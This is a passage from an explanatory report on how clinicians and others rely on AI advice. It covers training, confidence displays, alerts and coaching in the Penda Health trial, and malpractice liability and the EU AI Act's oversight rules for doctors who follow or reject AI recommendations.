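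Practice may therefore work better if the same system is sometimes right and sometimes wrong, in ways people can learn to recognise. The trivia teams in *AI, Take the Wheel* had this kind of experience, and their share of wrong answers fell from 28% to 18% over the rounds. But the topics changed between rounds, and there was no comparison group without practice.

People also need to judge their own ability accurately. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) cites research in which people whose self-confidence better matched their ability relied on AI more rationally. He, Kuiper and Gadiraju tested a tutorial that showed people how well they had done on logic questions. It helped people who had overrated themselves, who had been ignoring too much good advice. But it could make reliance worse among people who had underrated themselves, perhaps because learning they were better than they thought made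 them less willing to accept help.

There is little evidence on whether feedback improves clinicians' reliance on AI. None of the studies Jackson and colleagues reviewed gave clinicians feedback on their performance with AI. Only two took place in ordinary clinical work, and only one followed changes over time.

### Learning where the system fails

Training can also let people see a system fail before they depend on it. In *Misuse of automated decision aids* (2008), Bahner, Hüper and Manzey trained 24 people to manage faults in a simulated control system with an automated aid. Those who saw rare failures of the aid during training later checked more of the information needed to verify its advice, but still didn't check all of it. The experiment was about over-reliance, so it provides little evidence on whether seeing failures made people reject good advice. That risk is a concern because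 in Dietvorst and colleagues' 2015 experiments, people who saw a model make errors often abandoned it even though it outperformed them.

Simulators and practice cases can show people far more failures than they would see at work. If a system is wrong 2% of the time, a trainee would need about 1,000 ordinary cases to see 20 errors. A course could fit those 20 errors into 40 cases, but trainees might conclude that the system is wrong half the time. The course could tell them that it includes extra failures on purpose, then finish with a longer set of cases with a realistic error rate. This may let trainees see enough errors without overestimating how often the system fails, but it is untested.

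The kinds of failures trainees see also matter. Seeing more random errors can only make people warier, whereas seeing systematic errors can teach them when to rely on the system more and when to rely on it less.

The effect of general courses on AI is uncertain. In Jackson and colleagues' review, educational interventions did not change clinicians' trust. Knowing more about AI had no effect on clinicians' performance in one study and worsened it in another. In the Pakistani trial described earlier, physicians who had completed a 20-hour course still did worse when ChatGPT's recommendations contained errors.

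Another trial in Pakistan, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, had a more encouraging result. Of 58 physicians trained to use language models, those who could consult one scored 71.4% for diagnostic reasoning, against 42.6% for those with conventional resources. In the earlier American trial by Goh and colleagues, access to GPT-4 did not significantly help physicians. Both groups in the Pakistani trial were trained, so it measured the effect of access to the model and can't show whether training explains the difference between the two trials. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* does mention evidence that language models may help more when physicians are trained to use them. In the Pakistani trial, the model alone scored 11.5 percentage points higher than the physicians who consulted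 it, so they did not get its full benefit.

In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, 185 medical students attended a lecture on what AI can and cannot do, then diagnosed a case before and after consulting a chatbot. Their accuracy rose after they consulted it, but all of them had attended the lecture, so the study cannot isolate the lecture's effect.

### Showing how confident the system is

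A system is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, 90% of the recommendations it marks as 90% certain should be correct. Calibration alone may not help someone decide whether to accept a particular recommendation.

The AI in the previous section's example was right in 900 of 1,000 cases, so it would be calibrated if it marked every recommendation as 90% certain. It was right in 630 of the 660 cases where the person already agreed with it (95%), but in only 270 of the 340 where they disagreed (79%). The person would still do best by following it, but the 90% label would overstate its accuracy in the cases where they had to choose between its answer and their own. Designers should therefore also check stated confidence when users and the system disagree. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, using the AI's confidence to choose between its answer and the human's worked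 little better than chance in those cases.

Confidence displays can still help. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. A randomly assigned half of the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test, along with a traffic light and an accuracy rating for each recommendation. The ratings came from three other language models. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than the other half (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

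Because half of the recommendations were wrong, the trial mainly shows that the display can help when an AI makes many mistakes. The overall score doesn't show whether physicians also accepted more of the right recommendations, or which part of the display helped. If the three rating models tended to miss the same errors as ChatGPT, the traffic light would be green when physicians most needed a warning.

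High stated confidence can also encourage over-reliance. Jackson and colleagues describe a study in which showing the AI's certainty improved clinicians' diagnoses overall but worsened them when the AI expressed high certainty. Ibrahim and colleagues write that reliable confidence estimates are harder to calculate for language models than for older predictive systems.

### Explanations

Explanations have had mixed effects on clinicians' performance. Of the 13 studies in Jackson and colleagues' review that measured it, five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found a decline. In three studies, explanations did more harm when the AI was wrong, because they made its wrong answer more convincing.

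Explanations seem most useful when people can check them against the case at hand. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, explanations that cited specific clues in the question led people to abandon wrong answers 12% more often. But quotations and superficial similarities also swayed people, even though other features better predicted whether the AI was right. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* gives better evidence for explanations in medicine. Explaining the reasoning behind a diagnosis helped physicians find and correct a language model's errors, though only in written radiology cases.

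Explanations of a particular decision have worked better for clinicians than general accounts of how a model was built. The clinicians who used TREWS also learned to trust it from individual cases.

### Answering first and waiting

Some systems ask people to give their own answer before showing them the AI's advice. This makes people think about the case and records what they would have decided alone. It can also make them reluctant to change their minds, as with the dermatologists who corrected only 10% of their mistakes. Jackson and colleagues found only one study that compared the two orders, and clinicians in it performed better when they saw the AI's recommendation first.

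Asking people to answer before they see the AI's advice is most useful when they too often accept wrong advice, or when a hospital needs to measure reliance. It could be harmful if the AI is much more accurate than its users and they rarely change their first answers. In that case, a hospital could ask for first answers in only a random sample of cases.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) found in *To Trust or to Think* that designs that forced people to think, including one that made them wait for advice, reduced over-reliance compared with simply showing an explanation. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most. A forced wait also slows every case and could delay urgent treatment, so it makes little sense for collision or sepsis warnings.

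### Letting people adjust an algorithm

People are more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they can adjust its answer. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey asked people to forecast students' performance, and let them choose between a statistical model's forecasts and their own. In one experiment, about half of the participants chose the model when they could not change its forecasts. About 70% chose it when they could adjust each forecast, even by only two percentiles. Allowing larger adjustments made little difference, so participants seem to have wanted some control but not a lot.

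A limit on adjustments also limits how much accuracy people can lose, because changing a forecast by at most two percentiles can add at most two percentiles of error. Allowing these adjustments can be worthwhile if it leads more people to use the model. In the 2015 student experiment, the model was off by 22.1 percentiles on average and participants by 26.6. With those errors, the overall average would be about 24.4 if half of the participants used the model, and about 23.5 if 70% used it and their adjustments neither helped nor hurt on average.

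If every adjustment was as large as possible and in the wrong direction, the average error would be about 24.9, slightly worse than with the fixed model. Adjustments that bad are unlikely, and the participants who could adjust the model did better because more of them used it. But an organisation that can already get everyone to use the model has no such gain to offset any accuracy lost through adjustments. The approach also suits numerical forecasts better than decisions such as whether to operate, where there may be no small adjustment to make.

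### Graded alerts and coaching in Nairobi

Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi, Kenya, tried several of these ideas together in ordinary care. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes Penda's system, AI Consult, which used GPT-4o to check a patient's record as the clinician filled it in. A green tick meant the system had found no problem, and a yellow bell marked advice the clinician could open or leave. A red pop-up marked a serious concern, which the clinician had to acknowledge before continuing but could do so without changing the decision.

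An earlier version offered advice only when clinicians clicked a button. They used it in about 60% of visits and often did not act on correct advice. The new version checked every visit. Penda also tested the alert thresholds with its own staff. Red alerts had been firing for missing patient-history details that its clinicians did not usually record, so the team made that threshold more lenient.

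Penda randomly gave half of the clinicians in each clinic access to the alerts. The study covered 106 clinicians and nearly 40,000 visits in early 2025. For clinicians without access, the system ran silently, so the researchers knew which alerts those clinicians would have seen.

In the first month, clinicians who could see the alerts had training but no continuing coaching. At the start, 35% to 40% of visits ended with an unresolved red alert, both for these clinicians and for those who could not see the alerts, which suggests that clinicians who saw the alerts often did not act on them. Managers and experienced colleagues then began coaching clinicians, discussing cases where an alert had helped, and showing each clinician how often they left red alerts unresolved compared with their peers. The share of visits ending with an unresolved red alert fell to 20% among clinicians who could see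 the alerts and stayed at about 40% among the others.

Physicians who did not know which clinicians had access to the alerts judged that those with access made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors after the coaching began, compared with 6% and 4% fewer in the first month. Coaching may not explain all of this improvement. During the first month, Penda also revised the alerts and made the software faster, because many clinicians had been getting its advice too late. The ranges of uncertainty for the two periods also overlap, so the improvement may be partly chance.

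The physicians judged written records, so some of the apparent gain could reflect better record-keeping. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients whose clinicians had the alerts said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. This difference was not statistically significant. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

Clinicians with access also seem to have learned from the alerts. The share of visits in which the first check produced a red alert fell from 45% to 35% in their group and stayed at 45% to 50% in the group without access. Clinicians with access were making fewer mistakes before the system warned them. The study did not test whether the improvement would last if Penda removed the alerts.

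Penda's measure of ignored alerts could push clinicians towards over-reliance, because it rewards them for clearing alerts even when the AI is wrong. The physicians found treatment errors in 68% of the visits that ended with a red alert about treatment, and in 34% of those that ended with a green tick. The alerts were therefore informative, but the physicians found no serious error in nearly a third of the visits that ended with a red alert. In such cases, a clinician who wanted a better score might change a sound treatment. The feedback would be safer if an independent reviewer first checked a sample of the decisions and also looked for wrong advice that clinicians had accepted.

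After coaching, the clinicians who left the most red alerts unresolved improved at first, then slipped back. Korom and colleagues think these clinicians may have been generally disengaged, in which case more of the same feedback might not help.

Staff also need time to use the advice. Some clinicians at Penda wrote up a visit after the patient had gone to collect medicine, by which time it was too late to act on an alert. Penda coached them to write their notes during the visit. Fewer low-value alerts would also save time. In the earlier hospital example, adding a second, less accurate alert reduced the infections found from 160 to 108, so removing it would help even though some of its alerts were correct. Penda did not compare a graded system with a single type of alert, or a high alert threshold with a low one.

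### A programme the evidence would support

The evidence supports a programme like the one below for a hospital introducing a diagnostic AI that is more accurate than most of its staff. The programme would be less useful where staff have only seconds to respond and the system can act safely by itself, as Airbus autopilots do with collision advisories.

| Step | Evidence for it | What remains untested |
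|---|---|---|
| Run the AI silently on local patients, then correct its thresholds and list where it is weak | Penda did much of this before relying on its alerts | How much this step alone improves reliance |
| Show staff their own accuracy and the AI's on the same cases | He, Kuiper and Gadiraju's tutorial helped people who overrated themselves | Whether it helps clinicians, and how to avoid harming those who underrate themselves |
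| Give staff practice cases, with the right answer after each one | Feedback changed reliance in Jones and colleagues' experiments | Whether staff learn which advice to accept and still do so months later |
| Include examples of the AI's typical failures, then a set with a realistic error rate | Bahner and colleagues found that exposure to failures led people to check more | Whether the realistic set prevents people from rejecting too much good advice |
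| Use graded alerts and give staff time to act on them | Both were part of Penda's successful trial | The effect of each without coaching |
| Give each person regular feedback on overrides and on wrong advice they accepted | Penda gave feedback on ignored alerts | Feedback based on independent review, covering both errors |
| Repeat the practice when the software changes | An update can change where the system fails | How often staff need it |

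The hospital could test the programme by giving it to a random half of its staff first. Suppose staff accept 60% of helpful corrections and the programme is meant to raise this to 70%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement, the hospital would need about 350 chances for correction in each group, or about 1,300 cases per group with the AI in the previous section's example. Detecting the same improvement in how often staff resist wrong advice would take about 5,000 cases per group, because an accurate AI rarely gives wrong advice. Both case counts would be higher in practice, because decisions by the same person tend to be similar. The hospital could use simulated cases with extra AI errors to reduce the number needed, but it would still have to check decisions about real patients some months later to see whether the training had lasted.

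## Who is blamed when correct AI advice is ignored?

A court can hold someone liable for not using a reliable safety device even if the rest of the profession has been slow to adopt it. In the best-known example, a shipping case, the tugs *T.J. Hooper* and *Montrose* were towing coal barges north from Virginia in March 1928. They passed a safe harbour, the Delaware Breakwater, around midnight in fair weather, met a gale the next day, and each lost a barge. Four other tugs on the same route had taken shelter, and three of their captains testified that they had heard weather forecasts by radio. The *Hooper* and the *Montrose* had only their captains' own radios, which did not work properly.

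In *The T.J. Hooper*, the trial judge, Coxe (1931), held the tugs' owner liable, partly because he thought almost every coastal tug used a radio. On appeal, in *The Tj Hooper*, Hand (1932) found no such custom, since only one company supplied radios to its tugs, but he upheld the result. He wrote that common practice is usually reasonable, but that an entire trade "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices", so courts must ultimately decide what care requires.

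### How far the case applies to AI

The radios were an easier case than most AI. They were cheap, reliable if maintained, and let crews hear about weather they could not see. A diagnostic AI often uses the same scan as the radiologist, so it may add much less. Some tugs also had working radios already, so Hand did not have to fault a whole industry.

Both captains said they would have sheltered if they had heard the forecasts, although the *Hooper*'s captain later qualified his answer. A patient who sued a hospital for not buying an AI would similarly have to show that the doctor would have followed it. In the Barrett's oesophagus study, endoscopists repeated 154 of the 240 mistakes that the AI's advice could have corrected. A hospital could use such figures to argue that its doctors would probably have ignored the AI. Widespread under-reliance could therefore make it harder to hold hospitals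 liable for not adopting AI.

Courts also defer more to custom in medicine. Berz (2026) explains in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* that under English law, a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion accepts what the doctor did, provided that opinion has a logical basis. The requirement of a logical basis leaves room for Hand's principle. English courts have used this requirement to question doctors who did not use an available diagnostic test when the possible harm was unlikely but serious.

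### What mock jurors decide

Few real cases show how a jury would treat a doctor who ignored correct AI advice. Most malpractice suits settle out of court, and the head of the largest physician-owned malpractice insurer in the United States has seen almost no suits involving AI, according to KevinMD's *Why AI has outpaced medical malpractice law* (2026).

In a 2025 study in *NEJM AI*, Michael Bernstein and colleagues tested 1,334 members of the public as mock jurors. Each read about a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed, which left the patient with brain damage, or a lung cancer, which killed the patient. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* gives the share who sided with the patient or family.

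| What jurors read about the AI | Missed brain bleed | Missed lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI was involved | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| It also missed the problem | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| It also missed the problem, and 1% of its all-clear results are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| It flagged the problem | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| It flagged the problem, and 50% of its flags are wrong | 48.8% | 73.1% |

When the AI had correctly flagged the brain bleed, the share of jurors who sided with the patient was almost 17 percentage points higher than when no AI was used (*p* = 0.01). An AI that had also missed the problem made no clear difference. Telling jurors how often the AI's flags are wrong removed the extra blame in the brain-bleed case, but reduced it by less than six percentage points in the cancer case.

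Bernstein thinks people tend to assume that AI is nearly perfect, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). Radiologists who use AI are much more sceptical. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* surveyed 65 radiologists who had an AI tool for detecting brain bleeds. Only two said they trusted it when it conflicted with their first impression, and only 12 thought its false alarms were rare enough to be acceptable.

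Jurors heard the AI's overall error rate, but its error rate in cases where the radiologist disagreed would have been more useful. Suppose an AI flags 100 scans and 50 of them show a bleed. A radiologist working alone would spot 45 of those bleeds and correctly clear 49 of the other 50 scans. She disagrees with the AI on 54 scans, and five of these, or 9%, show a bleed. That may well justify another look, but it is far below the 50% rate across all the flagged scans.

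How a radiologist checks the scan also affects blame. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, a preprint, reports a follow-up to this research in which 282 mock jurors read that a radiologist had dismissed a correct AI flag for a brain bleed. When the radiologist had read the scan once, after seeing the flag, 106 of 142 jurors (75%) decided against the radiologist. When the radiologist had read it both before and after seeing the flag, 74 of 140 (53%) did. Bettelheim (2026) describes both the original research and the follow-up in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*.

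Reading twice may protect radiologists from blame more than it protects patients from mistakes. The radiologist made the same mistake in both versions, so the study does not show that a second reading prevents mistakes. A radiologist who has already given an answer may also be more reluctant to change it. AJMC (2026) notes that nobody knows whether reading twice would reduce blame when the AI misses the problem too.

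Mock jurors in these studies read short descriptions instead of hearing expert witnesses and debating a verdict. They also judged only the radiologist, so their answers don't show how much they would have blamed the hospital or the AI's developer.

### When the AI supports the doctor

Doctors can also harm patients by following AI advice. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer asked 2,000 US adults to judge doctors who accepted or rejected an AI's recommendation. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (2026), Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,202 Americans and extended it to 1,358 members of the German public and 248 German doctors. They included doctors because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts.

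Participants judged a scenario in which a hospital's AI recommended either a standard or a nonstandard dose of chemotherapy for a woman with ovarian cancer. The doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the treatment harmed the patient in every version. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision.

| Dose the doctor gave | Dose the AI recommended | US public | German public | German doctors |
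|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard | Nonstandard | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Nonstandard | Nonstandard | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Nonstandard | Standard | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

Among Americans, the AI's support raised the rating by 0.42 points whichever dose the doctor gave. All three groups gave their lowest rating to the doctor who went against both the AI and normal practice by rejecting advice to give the standard dose. When the AI recommended the nonstandard dose, participants rated accepting and rejecting it about the same. Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that malpractice law does not necessarily discourage doctors from using AI. They tested only one case, and even the lowest average was above the middle of the scale, so these ratings don't show how often a doctor would lose in court.

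### The double bind

These results suggest that jurors tend to punish doctors more for rejecting AI advice than for accepting it. A doctor can still lose a case for following wrong advice, because the final decision was the doctor's, or for rejecting correct advice, because the AI had given a warning. Bettelheim cites Johns Hopkins researchers who wrote that people consistently consider doctors more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators, because doctors seem to control how the technology is used.

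Although jurors may blame a doctor more for disagreeing with an AI, having one doesn't necessarily make her more likely to lose a lawsuit, because the AI can also prevent injuries. Suppose a radiologist working alone would miss 100 bleeds, and all 100 patients sue. At the mock jurors' rates, she would lose about 56 cases. With an AI that flags half of those bleeds, she would lose about 61 if she ignored every flag. She would lose about 48 if she acted on 36% of the flags in time to prevent harm, which is the share of correctable mistakes that the endoscopists corrected.

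Bernstein expects the fear of blame to lead doctors to order tests mainly to protect themselves, a practice called defensive medicine. His co-author Grayson Baird points out in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that this causes patients anxiety and discomfort and adds costs for everyone. This is a prediction, since the mock-jury studies did not observe what doctors do.

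Such testing would be wasteful in the hospital example from the first section, where 996 patients had an alert but a negative laboratory test, which left each with a 1.6% chance of infection. Checking them all would find 16 infections and prevent 320 units of harm, but the 980 needless checks would cause 980 units. Now suppose that fear of a lawsuit makes a doctor count a missed infection as 100 units of harm instead of 20. Her threshold for checking falls from 4.8% to about 1%, so she checks all 996. The same fear would do some good if it led staff to check alerts they had been ignoring even though the chance of infection was above 4.8%.

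Liability may also discourage doctors from consulting an AI at all. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Liability Concerns* (2023) describes a model by Tinglong Dai and colleagues, which predicted that doctors who might be sued would use AI least when they are unsure how to treat a patient.

### Should the law protect doctors?

In November 2026 the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US doctors' group, called for laws to protect doctors from liability when AI products they used as intended injure patients. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that the AMA wants AI companies to carry adequate insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance. If a hospital, insurer or other organisation requires doctors to use a particular AI, the AMA wants that organisation to be held responsible for harmful errors that result. *AMA lays out who should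 be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that an earlier AMA framework split responsibility among doctors, developers and health systems.

The AMA's best argument is that doctors may be unable to check the AI's inputs, which could include an outdated diagnosis or incomplete laboratory results. Developers can also use contracts to leave responsibility with doctors. In an Alabama wrongful-death case over a heart-screening tool, the software developer escaped liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors.

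But the proposal seems to address only half of the double bind. It would protect a doctor who followed wrong advice, but it might not protect one who rejected correct advice, because the AI product would not have caused the injury. If it didn't, doctors would face less legal risk by accepting advice they doubted than by rejecting it, which could increase over-reliance.

Berz would keep the clinician legally accountable but shift some of the burden of justifying an AI's use to those who design, approve and endorse it. A doctor who examines the patient is often the last person able to catch a wrong recommendation, and full immunity would weaken the doctor's incentive to look for one. Berz also argues that courts may draw conclusions against a party that failed to keep or disclose records within its control. That would give hospitals and developers a reason to record what the AI advised and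 why the doctor disagreed.

Hospitals generally want developers and vendors to monitor how AI systems perform, while the device makers' trade group opposes monitoring rules that add burdens regardless of a product's risk.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act mentions the risk of relying on AI too much but not too little. Article 14 applies to high-risk AI, which includes many medical devices and systems that help public agencies decide who gets benefits. Providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their capacities and limitations, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard, override or reverse their output.

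The Act became law in 2024. It originally set August 2026 as the starting date for most of these systems and August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 respectively, at the latest.

The Act's wording could encourage employees to reject AI advice. It names accepting wrong advice as an error, but an employee who rejects correct advice is using a power it guarantees. An employer following the Act may train staff to notice when they accept too much, and treat frequent overrides as proof that oversight works.

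On the other hand, a power to refuse protects people from systems that nobody has tested properly, as the benefit scandals showed. It also doesn't make every refusal reasonable, because a doctor who is free to override an AI can still be negligent in doing so. And staff who understand a system's capacities, as Article 14 intends, should know where it is more accurate than they are. These are persuasive reasons for the power to refuse, but they don't explain why the Act should name over-reliance and not under-reliance. Employers could correct the imbalance by training staff to avoid both errors and reviewing both.

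### When could a duty to use AI be justified?

Berz quotes some legal scholars who expect malpractice law to require AI in parts of diagnosis once it is demonstrably better than doctors. A lawyer in Bloomberg Tax's *Medical Pros Risk Malpractice Suits by Avoiding AI Innovation* (2025) said of the risk of being sued for not using AI, "I don't think we're there yet", but expected AI to change the standard of care the law requires.

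Berz argues that better average accuracy is not enough to justify a duty to follow AI advice, partly because it can hide harm to minority groups. Suppose doctors are right for 85% of patients in each of two groups, while an AI is right for 92% of the 900 patients in one group but only 70% of the 100 in the other. Following the AI for everyone would give 898 correct diagnoses instead of the doctors' 850, but 15 more wrong diagnoses in the smaller group. Following it only for the larger group would give 913 correct diagnoses. A duty should therefore depend on evidence from the hospital's own patients, with error rates for each group.

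Berz also limits the duty to cases where an institution has endorsed the AI and doctors have enough information to interpret each output. The first condition is easier to defend than the second, because clinicians can use a system well without fully understanding it, as they did with TREWS. A doctor may have enough reason to use a system with a good record and known weaknesses even if nobody can explain a particular output.

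The duty should usually fall on organisations first. The court in the *T.J. Hooper* case held the tugs' owner liable for not supplying radios, and a radiologist can't normally buy an AI for a hospital. Breast screening is a plausible place to start imposing this duty, given the results of the Swedish trial.

A duty to consult an AI is easier to justify than a duty to obey it. Pilots must obey a resolution advisory because they have only seconds to act and another crew may be relying on them. Doctors often have time for a second opinion, and obeying a wrong AI can be dangerous. In the mock brain-bleed case, the patient received a clot-dissolving drug, which can be disastrous in a bleed but is urgent for many other stroke patients. A doctor who disagrees with an AI should therefore be able to contest its advice, for example by asking another specialist to read the scan. These reviews take staff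 time, and LungIMPACT needed about 28,000 of them.

Patients should also have some say. *Algorithmic Medicine and the Duty to Disclose* (2026) argues that doctors should tell patients when AI plays a meaningful part in a diagnosis, but need not give them a veto or a human-only diagnosis. Where time allows, doctors could also tell patients when they disagree with the AI about something serious. A patient who knew that the radiologist had dismissed a possible cancer flagged by the AI could then decide whether another scan was worth the cost and worry.
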